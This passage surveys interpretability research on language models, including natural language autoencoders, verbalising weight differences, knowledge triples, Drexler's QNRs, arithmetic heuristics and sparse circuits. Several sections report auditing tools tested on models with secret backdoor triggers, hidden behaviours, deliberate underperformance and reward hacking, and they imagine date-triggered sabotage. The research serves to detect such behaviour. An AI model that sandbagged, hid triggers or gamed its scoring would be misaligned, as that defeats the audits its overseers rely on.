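An oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this limit by training two models together. One turns an activation h into a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both learn to reduce the squared difference between h and the rebuilt version ĥ, and the usual score is

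share explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. For three Claude models, the score reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires readable English, so training begins with summaries of texts written by Claude, and a penalty discourages the first model from drifting away from that style.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

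But many of the claims are false. For Opus 4.6, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* found that claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, claims about people or other named things 28%, and claims about details 24%. For instance, a description of a text about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows the error rate for claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

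Rebuilding an activation from a description does not show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a shelf mark leads to one book in a library without describing its contents. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this with an experiment that trained one autoencoder from sensible summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The one trained from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims were true. The other's share of true claims also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. Both kinds of description usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the rebuilding. The model was small and had little training data, so the percentages may not carry over to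 larger models, but the gap between rebuilding and truth probably does.

Researchers therefore need other ways to check a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsens the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

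The strongest check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed this to "mouse", along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal link, but point out that the model may respond to the edit as it would to a new instruction. The test can't show whether the original activation was a plan, a belief or something else.

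Better training helps only up to a point. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalised false ones in a short final stage, which made the descriptions of activations substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of ordinary training, but some later fell, perhaps because details that help an auditor do not always help to rebuild an activation. In their most encouraging result, Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The activations seem to have held information that the model could not report when asked.

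### Putting weight changes into words

A description of activations covers one input at a time, whereas the weights determine what the network does on every input. Researchers who try to describe weights in words usually start with the changes made by fine-tuning, because they know what they trained the model to do.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small changes to a model's weights. Each change made the model refer to a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if a message began with a secret three-digit code. They then trained a further adapter that makes the changed model name its topic when asked. On 100 changes not used in training, the answers averaged about 4.8 out of 5 for two models. But an adapter trained on topics scored close to the minimum of 1 on models trained on news stories. They also trained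 adapters to report the code, and these failed on all 100 changes in each of five models.

They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour it controls. A program can check a password against a scrambled copy, so anyone who reads the code can see what the correct password does but can't work out the password itself. Trained networks may not work this way, but Astra also failed to find triggers in poisoned models in the Turing researchers' tests.

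More varied training examples help. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter on hundreds of models with many kinds of behaviour, then tested it on 56 models trained to hide something. The adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of them. An AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool, although the investigator could make ten guesses about each model. False alarms were common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers about two models that underperformed on purpose, and in 15.8% of its answers about models that did not. For a model trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system, the adapter reported 16 of 52 related behaviours but never the aim behind them.

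Results are much worse when the question gives no clue about what to look for. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a model to describe weight changes in response to general questions such as what it had just learned. At least one of 100 attempts was right for only 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. They had checked that the changes did teach those facts, so the information was in the weights but the model failed to describe it.

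### From words to weights

Changing weights to match a description seems to be easier than describing a weight change. Chen and colleagues' method failed to describe most weight changes, but it could still shift a model's behaviour in a described direction. They gave their reader a description of a desired behaviour and calculated which weights to remove to make the description fit the model better. Removing 0.5% of the rows they considered raised the original model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1%. Using a description of fewer refusals instead lowered it to 55.4%.

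Mazzawi and colleagues (2025) turn a prompt into a weight change by calculation. Suppose a layer with weights W receives the activation a for a token when there is no prompt, and a_p when there is one. Changing the weights by

ΔW = W(a_p − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

makes the layer treat a exactly as it used to treat a_p, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa_p. The formula is exact for only one token, so they also derive an approximate change that works across tokens. Program-as-Weights, which compiles an English description into a small neural component, has a similar purpose.

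In all these cases, the English text describes what someone wanted the weights to do. The text is short and readable, but unlike a compiler, none of these methods guarantees that the weights do this or that they do nothing else.

### Facts as triples

At the formal end, a triple states a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Vienna, currency, euro). *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) introduced GPTKB, a project that extracts millions of triples from a language model by prompting it with questions. Its first run began with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model generated triples about Bush and identified the names among the objects, and the program then prompted it about each of those names. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that after ten rounds, GPT-4o mini had produced 101 million triples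 about 2.9 million entities, and that the run took 27 hours and cost $3,500. A later version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), extracted 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

The list is fairly compact. Identifying one of 2.9 million entities takes 21.5 bits, and identifying one of the run's 567,000 relations takes 19.1, so a triple that links two entities takes about 62 bits. Without the names, all 101 million triples would take about 780 megabytes, as much as 390 million weights at 16 bits each. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini, but the model is presumably much larger.

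Some of the triples are wrong. The entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham is mostly correct but lists a spouse who doesn't exist. GPTKB includes such errors on purpose because it aims to record what the model treats as true, and *GPTKB Studio* (2026) says checking the triples requires outside evidence. The triples are also inconsistent in form. The entry for Vienna contains (Vienna, capital, Austria), which a program reading it literally would take to mean that Austria is the capital of Vienna. The very large number of relations suggests the model often worded the same relation in different ways. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) merges duplicate entities and relations during construction, and has 38.4 million triples with 207,600 relations.

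*GPTKB Studio* calls the extracted knowledge a lower bound, because the wording of the questions affects which facts the model gives. Two teams that word their questions differently could therefore get different lists from the same model. These lists contain the model's answers but don't show how the network stores or finds them.

Triples are unsuitable for much of what people say. The sentence "Most ferries skip the island when the tide is low" becomes (ferries, skip, island), which drops "most" and the condition. Naming the event and attaching several triples to it, including (event 1, condition, low tide), would restore the condition, but "most" and "low" would still have no exact values. A triple also can't show that a model gives a 60% probability to one birthplace and 30% to another. Triples are least suited to procedures. For example, every entry in the table for addition modulo 113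 relates three numbers, so each would need more than one triple.

### Drexler's proposal

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposed quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs, which keep the structure of language but replace its words with vectors and its syntax with graphs (networks of linked points). Drexler was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Language for Intelligent Machines* summarises a 175-page report.

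1. Human knowledge grows because people read, assess and write things worth keeping. Machines need to do the same to match human intellectual work.
2. A language gets its expressive power from its components and its structure, which in English are words and syntax.
3. A vector can stand for any word, and also for things that no word picks out, such as one particular face.
4. A graph can represent the structure of any sentence, and also structures that no sentence has.
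5. Vectors linked in graphs can therefore express everything that natural language can, and more.
6. They are also practical, because networks can learn them by gradient descent, search billions of them by similarity and reason with them.

Drexler concludes that machines can and should write in this form. In a simplified version, the sentence about ferries might look like this:

```
A  ferries      (0.81, 0.12, 0.85)
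B  skip         (0.07, 0.93, 0.40)
C  the island   (0.55, 0.31, 0.02)
D  the tide     (0.20, 0.64, 0.15)

B --who--> A     B --what--> C     B --when--> D
```

The English words are only to help the reader, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the last number in A is the share of ferries and the last number in D is the height of the tide, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). "Most" then becomes 85% and "low" becomes 15%. A second statement about the same island can link to C, so no reader has to work out which island "it" refers to. Real vectors would have hundreds of numbers, and a property like the height of the tide would usually be spread across many of them.

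Premises 3 and 4 are hard to dispute, since anyone can assign a separate vector to each word. But the conclusion in 5 concerns only what the medium could express, and Drexler says that showing it would strongly outperform natural language in practice needs a much longer argument. Greater expressive power doesn't make a form readable either, since people by definition have no words for what vectors can express beyond words. Drexler's hope for readability rests on a separate argument that the parts would tend to have distinct meanings and explicit links, so people could inspect and correct them one at a time.

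The most obvious objection is that nobody can read a vector without a decoder. Drexler proposes training systems to translate between English and QNRs, which would provide one. He accepts that the translation would lose detail, and that in the worst case people might recognise the topic of a passage but not its content. The natural language autoencoders have since shown something like this, getting themes right much more often than details. A medium that systems learn to translate from the start might be translated more accurately than activations, which developed without that requirement.

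A vector's meaning may also change when developers retrain a system, which would make old records misleading. Small changes seem to do little harm, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on one model still work well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. But a different model may be unable to interpret the same activations. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on currencies fell from 79% to 0% when Ministral, instead of Llama 3 itself, learned to describe Llama 3's activations. One remedy is to fix a list of permitted vectors and store each as a number, which Drexler suggests to save space. This would give up some of the vectors' extra expressive power, and an entry's meaning could still change, as the meanings of words do.

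A further objection is that, if the system remains equally capable, restricting the store to readable pieces only moves the computation that people could not follow, presumably into the networks that read and write the store. Drexler replies that it matters where knowledge is kept, because the networks that drive a car or hold a conversation could stay opaque while drawing on a shared body of facts that people can correct. This is a reasonable answer for facts, but it leaves skills as unreadable as before.

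The proposal is for a medium that future systems would write in. It offers no way to translate the weights of existing networks, so even if it succeeded completely, people would still not know what today's models have learned.

Developers have built parts of the QNR design. Drexler says there is no sharp line between QNRs and representations already in use. Meta's Large Concept Model (2024) predicts the next sentence as a single vector and then converts it into text, so it has the vectors but no graph. Microsoft's KBLaM (2025) turns triples into pairs of vectors that a language model can use as it generates text, which amounts to a very simple graph. No widely used system appears to store most of its knowledge as full QNRs.

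### The media on the five tests

| | English | Triples | Vectors in graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | For rough statements | For facts | Depends on the size and number of vectors |
| Standard | No, wordings vary | If everyone uses the same names | If everyone uses the same vectors |
| Readable | Yes | Yes, one fact at a time | Only with a decoder |
| Faithful | Each claim needs testing | No, they record answers | Yes, if the system works from them |
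| Complete | Only roughly | No, they leave out procedures | Only for what the system stores |

The entries for faithfulness depend more on where a description comes from than on its medium. If a system looked up its facts in a list of triples, that list would be faithful too, because changing a triple would change what the system does. And a decoder can give a false English description of a faithful vector.

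A description could combine several forms, with triples for facts, programs for procedures, and notes in English to explain what each part is for, as comments do in software. The notes would need to be checked separately, because a program runs the same way whether its comments are right or wrong.

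## Whether a complete description could still be read

Premise 5 is that the parts of a description combine into a whole that people can still read. The case against it is that large models are useful because they hold a great many facts, exceptions and rules of thumb, and a description that covers all of these will be very long. Keeping only the main patterns would shorten it but leave out the rare cases, which a safety inspector most needs to see.

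Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this argument in terms of file sizes in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model.

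It is fairer to judge a complete description by how long it would take to read than by whether it fits in a paragraph. Programmers work on operating systems without keeping the whole system in mind.

### The reading time

Suppose a model has a million neurons and someone has described each one in a sentence of 20 words. If a person reads 240 words a minute, the calculation is:

1,000,000 neurons × 20 words = 20 million words

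20 million words ÷ 240 words a minute ≈ 83,000 minutes ≈ 1,390 hours

That is about 174 eight-hour days, so a determined person could finish in under a year. But they would know only roughly what each neuron responds to, and not how the neurons affect one another.

The connections take far longer to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a transformer with one layer, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million weights. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder entries, so that each connection would link things a person might be able to name, such as tokens, positions in the text and transcoder entries. Giving every such connection its own weight produced about 331 million weights. Removing the 85% with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.07, but the remaining 50 million or so would still take a person 35 years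 of full-time work to read at one sentence each.

Some of these connections are accidents. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely to come next, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference, and attribute them to the limited space through which the model's parts pass information. Someone who wants to know what the model has usefully learned can skip them, but a complete and faithful description has to include them because they could affect the output on an unusual text.

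The total also depends on the choice of units. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would need far fewer connections if someone found better units. For example, if the model treats all word-ending tokens alike, one connection from an "end of a word" unit could replace thousands from individual tokens. Nobody has yet found such units for this model.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

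Subtraction has a short description, unlike facts about balloons. A model that had learned the usual procedure for subtraction would need only a short entry for it, so arithmetic is a test of whether models use short procedures when they exist.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the model compute the answer there. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these 16 layers are enough to produce correct answers.

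Each of these neurons follows a partial rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are equal. No single rule picks out 158, but many of them make it slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For each of the four operations, they matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to a type of rule that a person can state. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less.

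About 500,000 additions use numbers and give answers no greater than 1,000, and one line of Python can compute them all. At 20 words per rule, the model's 3,200 rules for addition would come to 64,000 words, about the length of a short novel. That is much shorter than a table of the answers but much longer than the procedure people learn at school.

A person could read those rules in an afternoon, but they wouldn't know which problems the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. On average, more neurons had a rule that applied to the problems it got wrong, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. To predict the errors, a reader would need the exact strength of every neuron on every problem. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who argue that compressing a model into its main features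 loses the edge cases.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a simpler method, in which models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. That would make the description much shorter. But Kantamneni and Tegmark do not know exactly how the model computes the position of the sum, and they accept that it may combine the clock with other methods. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites other evidence of orderly procedures, including attention heads that pass on the carried digit.

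A later result makes the bag of heuristics look more manageable. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. A compact set of neurons served all three formats and mostly followed the same types of rule in each, so one list of rules can cover them all. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activations already favoured the right answer, so this is better evidence that the formats share neurons than of why the model failed.

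### The range of inputs

In November 2026, testingthewaters argued that how hard a network is to interpret depends on the texts the interpretation has to cover. They suggested testing explanations on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and documents that developers emphasise late in training, such as a statement of how the model should behave.

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe two cases in which an explanation became less accurate when researchers tested it on a wider range of text. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used another set of sentences. Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying which parts of a 70-billion-weight model handled one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's behaviour less well.

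A wider range of inputs doesn't always require a longer description. Olah mentions avoiding the problem by studying toy networks with few possible inputs or by explaining a network's behaviour only near one input. He prefers to look for something like a program's code, which covers all inputs without listing them. The description has to grow only where the model uses separate rules for separate inputs, but the research on arithmetic suggests that large models do this even when one procedure would be enough. The 3,200 rules for addition cover only numbers up to 1,000, which Llama 3 8B reads as single tokens. Larger numbers would presumably need more rules.

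### Ways to use a description too long to read

People use encyclopedias without reading them from beginning to end. Someone who wants to know why a model answered 158 could look up the neurons that were active and read a few pages. This is a good reply to the length argument for anyone who starts with a specific question, such as a developer who wants to correct a false belief. Looking up entries is less helpful to a safety inspector, who may not know which ones to look up. The danger could also come from a combination of entries that each seem harmless, such as one neuron for a date and another for a company's name that together trigger sabotage.

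A description can also have layers, from coarse to fine. The top layer might state that the model can subtract numbers up to 1,000 with occasional errors. The next could list the types of rule the model uses, and the lowest could describe its 3,200 neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from the top, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

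A layered description saves time only if its upper layers cover everything important in the lower ones. If the lowest layer describes a neuron that makes the model sabotage code on a certain date, but the summary above it mentions only "dates", an inspector has no reason to look further. Whoever writes the summary therefore has to read everything beneath it and recognise what matters.

An AI system could do that reading, since 20 million words is manageable for a machine, and it could answer questions about the whole description. This would make a long description useful for finding problems but much less useful for ruling them out, because people can check only some of the system's answers by experiment. If it reports that 12 neurons make a model switch to Russian, a researcher can turn them off and see what happens. But no single experiment can confirm a report that nothing in the model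 is dangerous, so the inspector has to trust that the system was thorough and honest.

### When descriptions of parts describe the whole

Dividing the reading among people or machines works only if correct descriptions of the parts combine into a correct description of the whole network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, published in May 2026 by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, sets out formal conditions for this. It represents a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box is a part that performs a computation.

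The first condition is that an explanation built from the diagram must agree with one based on the network's observable behavior. The second is that each box's explanation must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild what the box computes, within a chosen margin of error. The description "a mathematical function" is true of a box but fails the second condition. The label "Colorado" for a neuron also fails, because nobody could calculate the neuron's activations from it. If every box passes, a person can understand the boxes one at a time and combine the explanations by following the wires.

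The margin of error must be chosen carefully in deep networks, because small errors can grow on the way to the output. If each of ten layers doubles the error it receives, an error of 0.001 at the start becomes about 1 by the end. So explanations of the parts can each seem accurate enough but together give a wrong account of the whole network.

Many explanations can meet both conditions, and the framework prefers the one with the shortest total description:

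total = L(wiring) + Σ L(box) + L(meanings)

The first two terms are the bits needed to state the wiring diagram and what each box computes. The third is the bits needed to connect the boxes to ideas that people understand. Suppose the wiring takes 1,000 bits, the boxes 8,000 and the meanings 3,000, for a total of 12,000. Splitting the boxes into smaller ones might raise the wiring to 2,000 bits and reduce the boxes to 5,000, a net reduction of 2,000. If the new boxes are harder to interpret and the meanings now take 4,500 bits, the total falls to 11,500 and the split is still worthwhile. If the meanings take 6,000, the total rises to 13,000 and the split makes the explanation worse, even though the mathematical part is shorter.

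Researchers can calculate the first two terms but have no agreed way to measure the third, which depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that shorter diagrams will usually be easier to understand, because a capable model probably relies on many of the same regularities as people do. Their proofs do not depend on this conjecture. They also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be divided into simple pieces whose number grows only polynomially. But a network's additions and multiplications are already simple pieces of this kind, and there are far too many of them to read. The framework gives a standard for judging descriptions but does not show that a short one exists for a large model.

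### Training networks with few connections

Another option is to train networks to be readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has just a few connections, so the network can't spread one concept over many neurons as easily, and a person can more easily trace what each neuron does.

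The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron or a channel that carries a single number, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. It works in two steps:

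1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, much like one of the programs that Huang and colleagues decompiled. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. People used the description to predict errors they had not yet seen, which is strong evidence that it is readable.

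These small circuits cover only the chosen tasks. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges in total, and the task uses nine of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 edges, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. A description of what these components do on all Python code would also have to explain the edges that the tasks don't use.

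Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, and they concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

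Limiting how many neurons are active may reduce a model's efficiency less than limiting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A language model given a neuron's description was 87% accurate at telling which passages activated that neuron, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. A single prediction typically needed about 12 neurons. They estimate that a model with 8 active neurons per layer has to be only 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to perform equally well. But nobody has shown that this trade-off holds for large models trained on varied text.

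### Circuits that look right but are not faithful

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* counts the work on sparse circuits as progress towards a full understanding of neural networks. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with natural language and also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But he found that the search for small circuits can produce ones the model doesn't use.

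In one test, he looked for a circuit that, after phrases such as "when Leo ran", would predict "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this arbitrary task, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. With enough nodes to choose from, the search can apparently create a new mechanism just by removing selected parts of the model.

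Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The two people had different genders in every example used to search for circuits, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on this shortcut. Many of Drori's circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. Such a circuit would be easy to understand, but anyone who trusted it would predict the model's behaviour incorrectly. Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their average values, whereas Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

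*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights without choosing a task in advance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed across a wide sample of its training text. A language model wrote a short Python function to predict where the weight matters. They tested the function on new text by restoring the weight only where the function predicted it would matter, and then only everywhere else. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description, and the functions describe only where a weight matters, not what it contributes.

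### Circuits with proven formulas

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) go further and accept a network only if they can prove that it matches a formula. Their small circuits learn relations from examples, such as who is whose grandparent in a family tree, or which points in a graph are reachable within four steps. After training, a procedure extracts a logical formula from the circuit's weights by calculating the range of values the circuit can produce in each possible case. Thrun's method for proving rules uses a similar idea.

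For instance, one circuit learned to tell whether a person has a father. Its output always lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for people without a father in the tree, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for people with one. A positive output means yes, so the extracted formula is "there is someone who is this person's father". A second check proves that this formula is equivalent to the intended one for every family tree or graph of the permitted kind, however large. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, without the rounding that computers do.

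The method succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 on four supporting ones, with at least one success on each task. The proofs were much stricter than ordinary testing. For one relation between sisters, six of the ten circuits made no errors on the test data, but only one passed the proof. Of the other five, some were wrong on cases the tests had missed, and the check was inconclusive for others.

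Circuits that pass become named parts for later ones. The circuit for reaching a point within six steps combines two earlier circuits, for two steps and four. A reader who already knows both parts only has to learn how they fit together, and the proofs for the parts carry over to the whole. Premise 5 holds here without loss of faithfulness or completeness. But the check required the right formula in advance, and each circuit had at most 12 hidden units. No one has a formula for what a language model should do, so a language model can't be checked this way.

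### What readable networks reveal about ordinary ones

A network trained to be readable might solve a task differently from an ordinary network, as the clock and pizza algorithms show. But there is some evidence that sparse and ordinary models work alike. Both failed on long nested lists, and Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of model mostly have trouble predicting the same tokens.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records which quotation mark opened a string, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.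 These results show that a readable model can be a useful guide to an ordinary one, but not that the ordinary model would have used the same circuit, since the bridges were trained to make the two models correspond.

Korznikov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction and distilled a sparse block of their model into an ordinary dense one. Each neuron in the dense block mixed the roles of about 150 neurons from the sparse block. So a network whose neurons are hard to read can compute nearly the same thing as one whose neurons are easy to read. This doesn't show that every ordinary network has a readable counterpart, because this dense block was made from a readable one.

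Gao and colleagues think it would be too expensive to train a sparse counterpart that covers everything the best current models do. They suggest training one only for a narrow set of important situations, such as those where a model might deceive someone or refuse a request. The description would be shorter and cheaper to produce, but someone would have to choose the situations in advance, and dangerous behaviour could still appear in others.
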